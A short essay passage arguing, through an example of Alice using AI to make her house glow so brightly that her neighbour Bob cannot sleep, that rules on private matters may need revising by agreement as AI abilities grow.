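Help from a powerful AI can also change how a permitted action affects other people. Alice's right to paint her house blue dates from when people painted with brushes and ladders. With an AI's help, she could cover the house in panels that glow so brightly that Bob can't sleep, and she would still only be choosing the colour of her own house. A list of private matters that was reasonable when it was written may therefore need revising as the AI's abilities grow, and Alice is one of the people who would have to agree to the revision.
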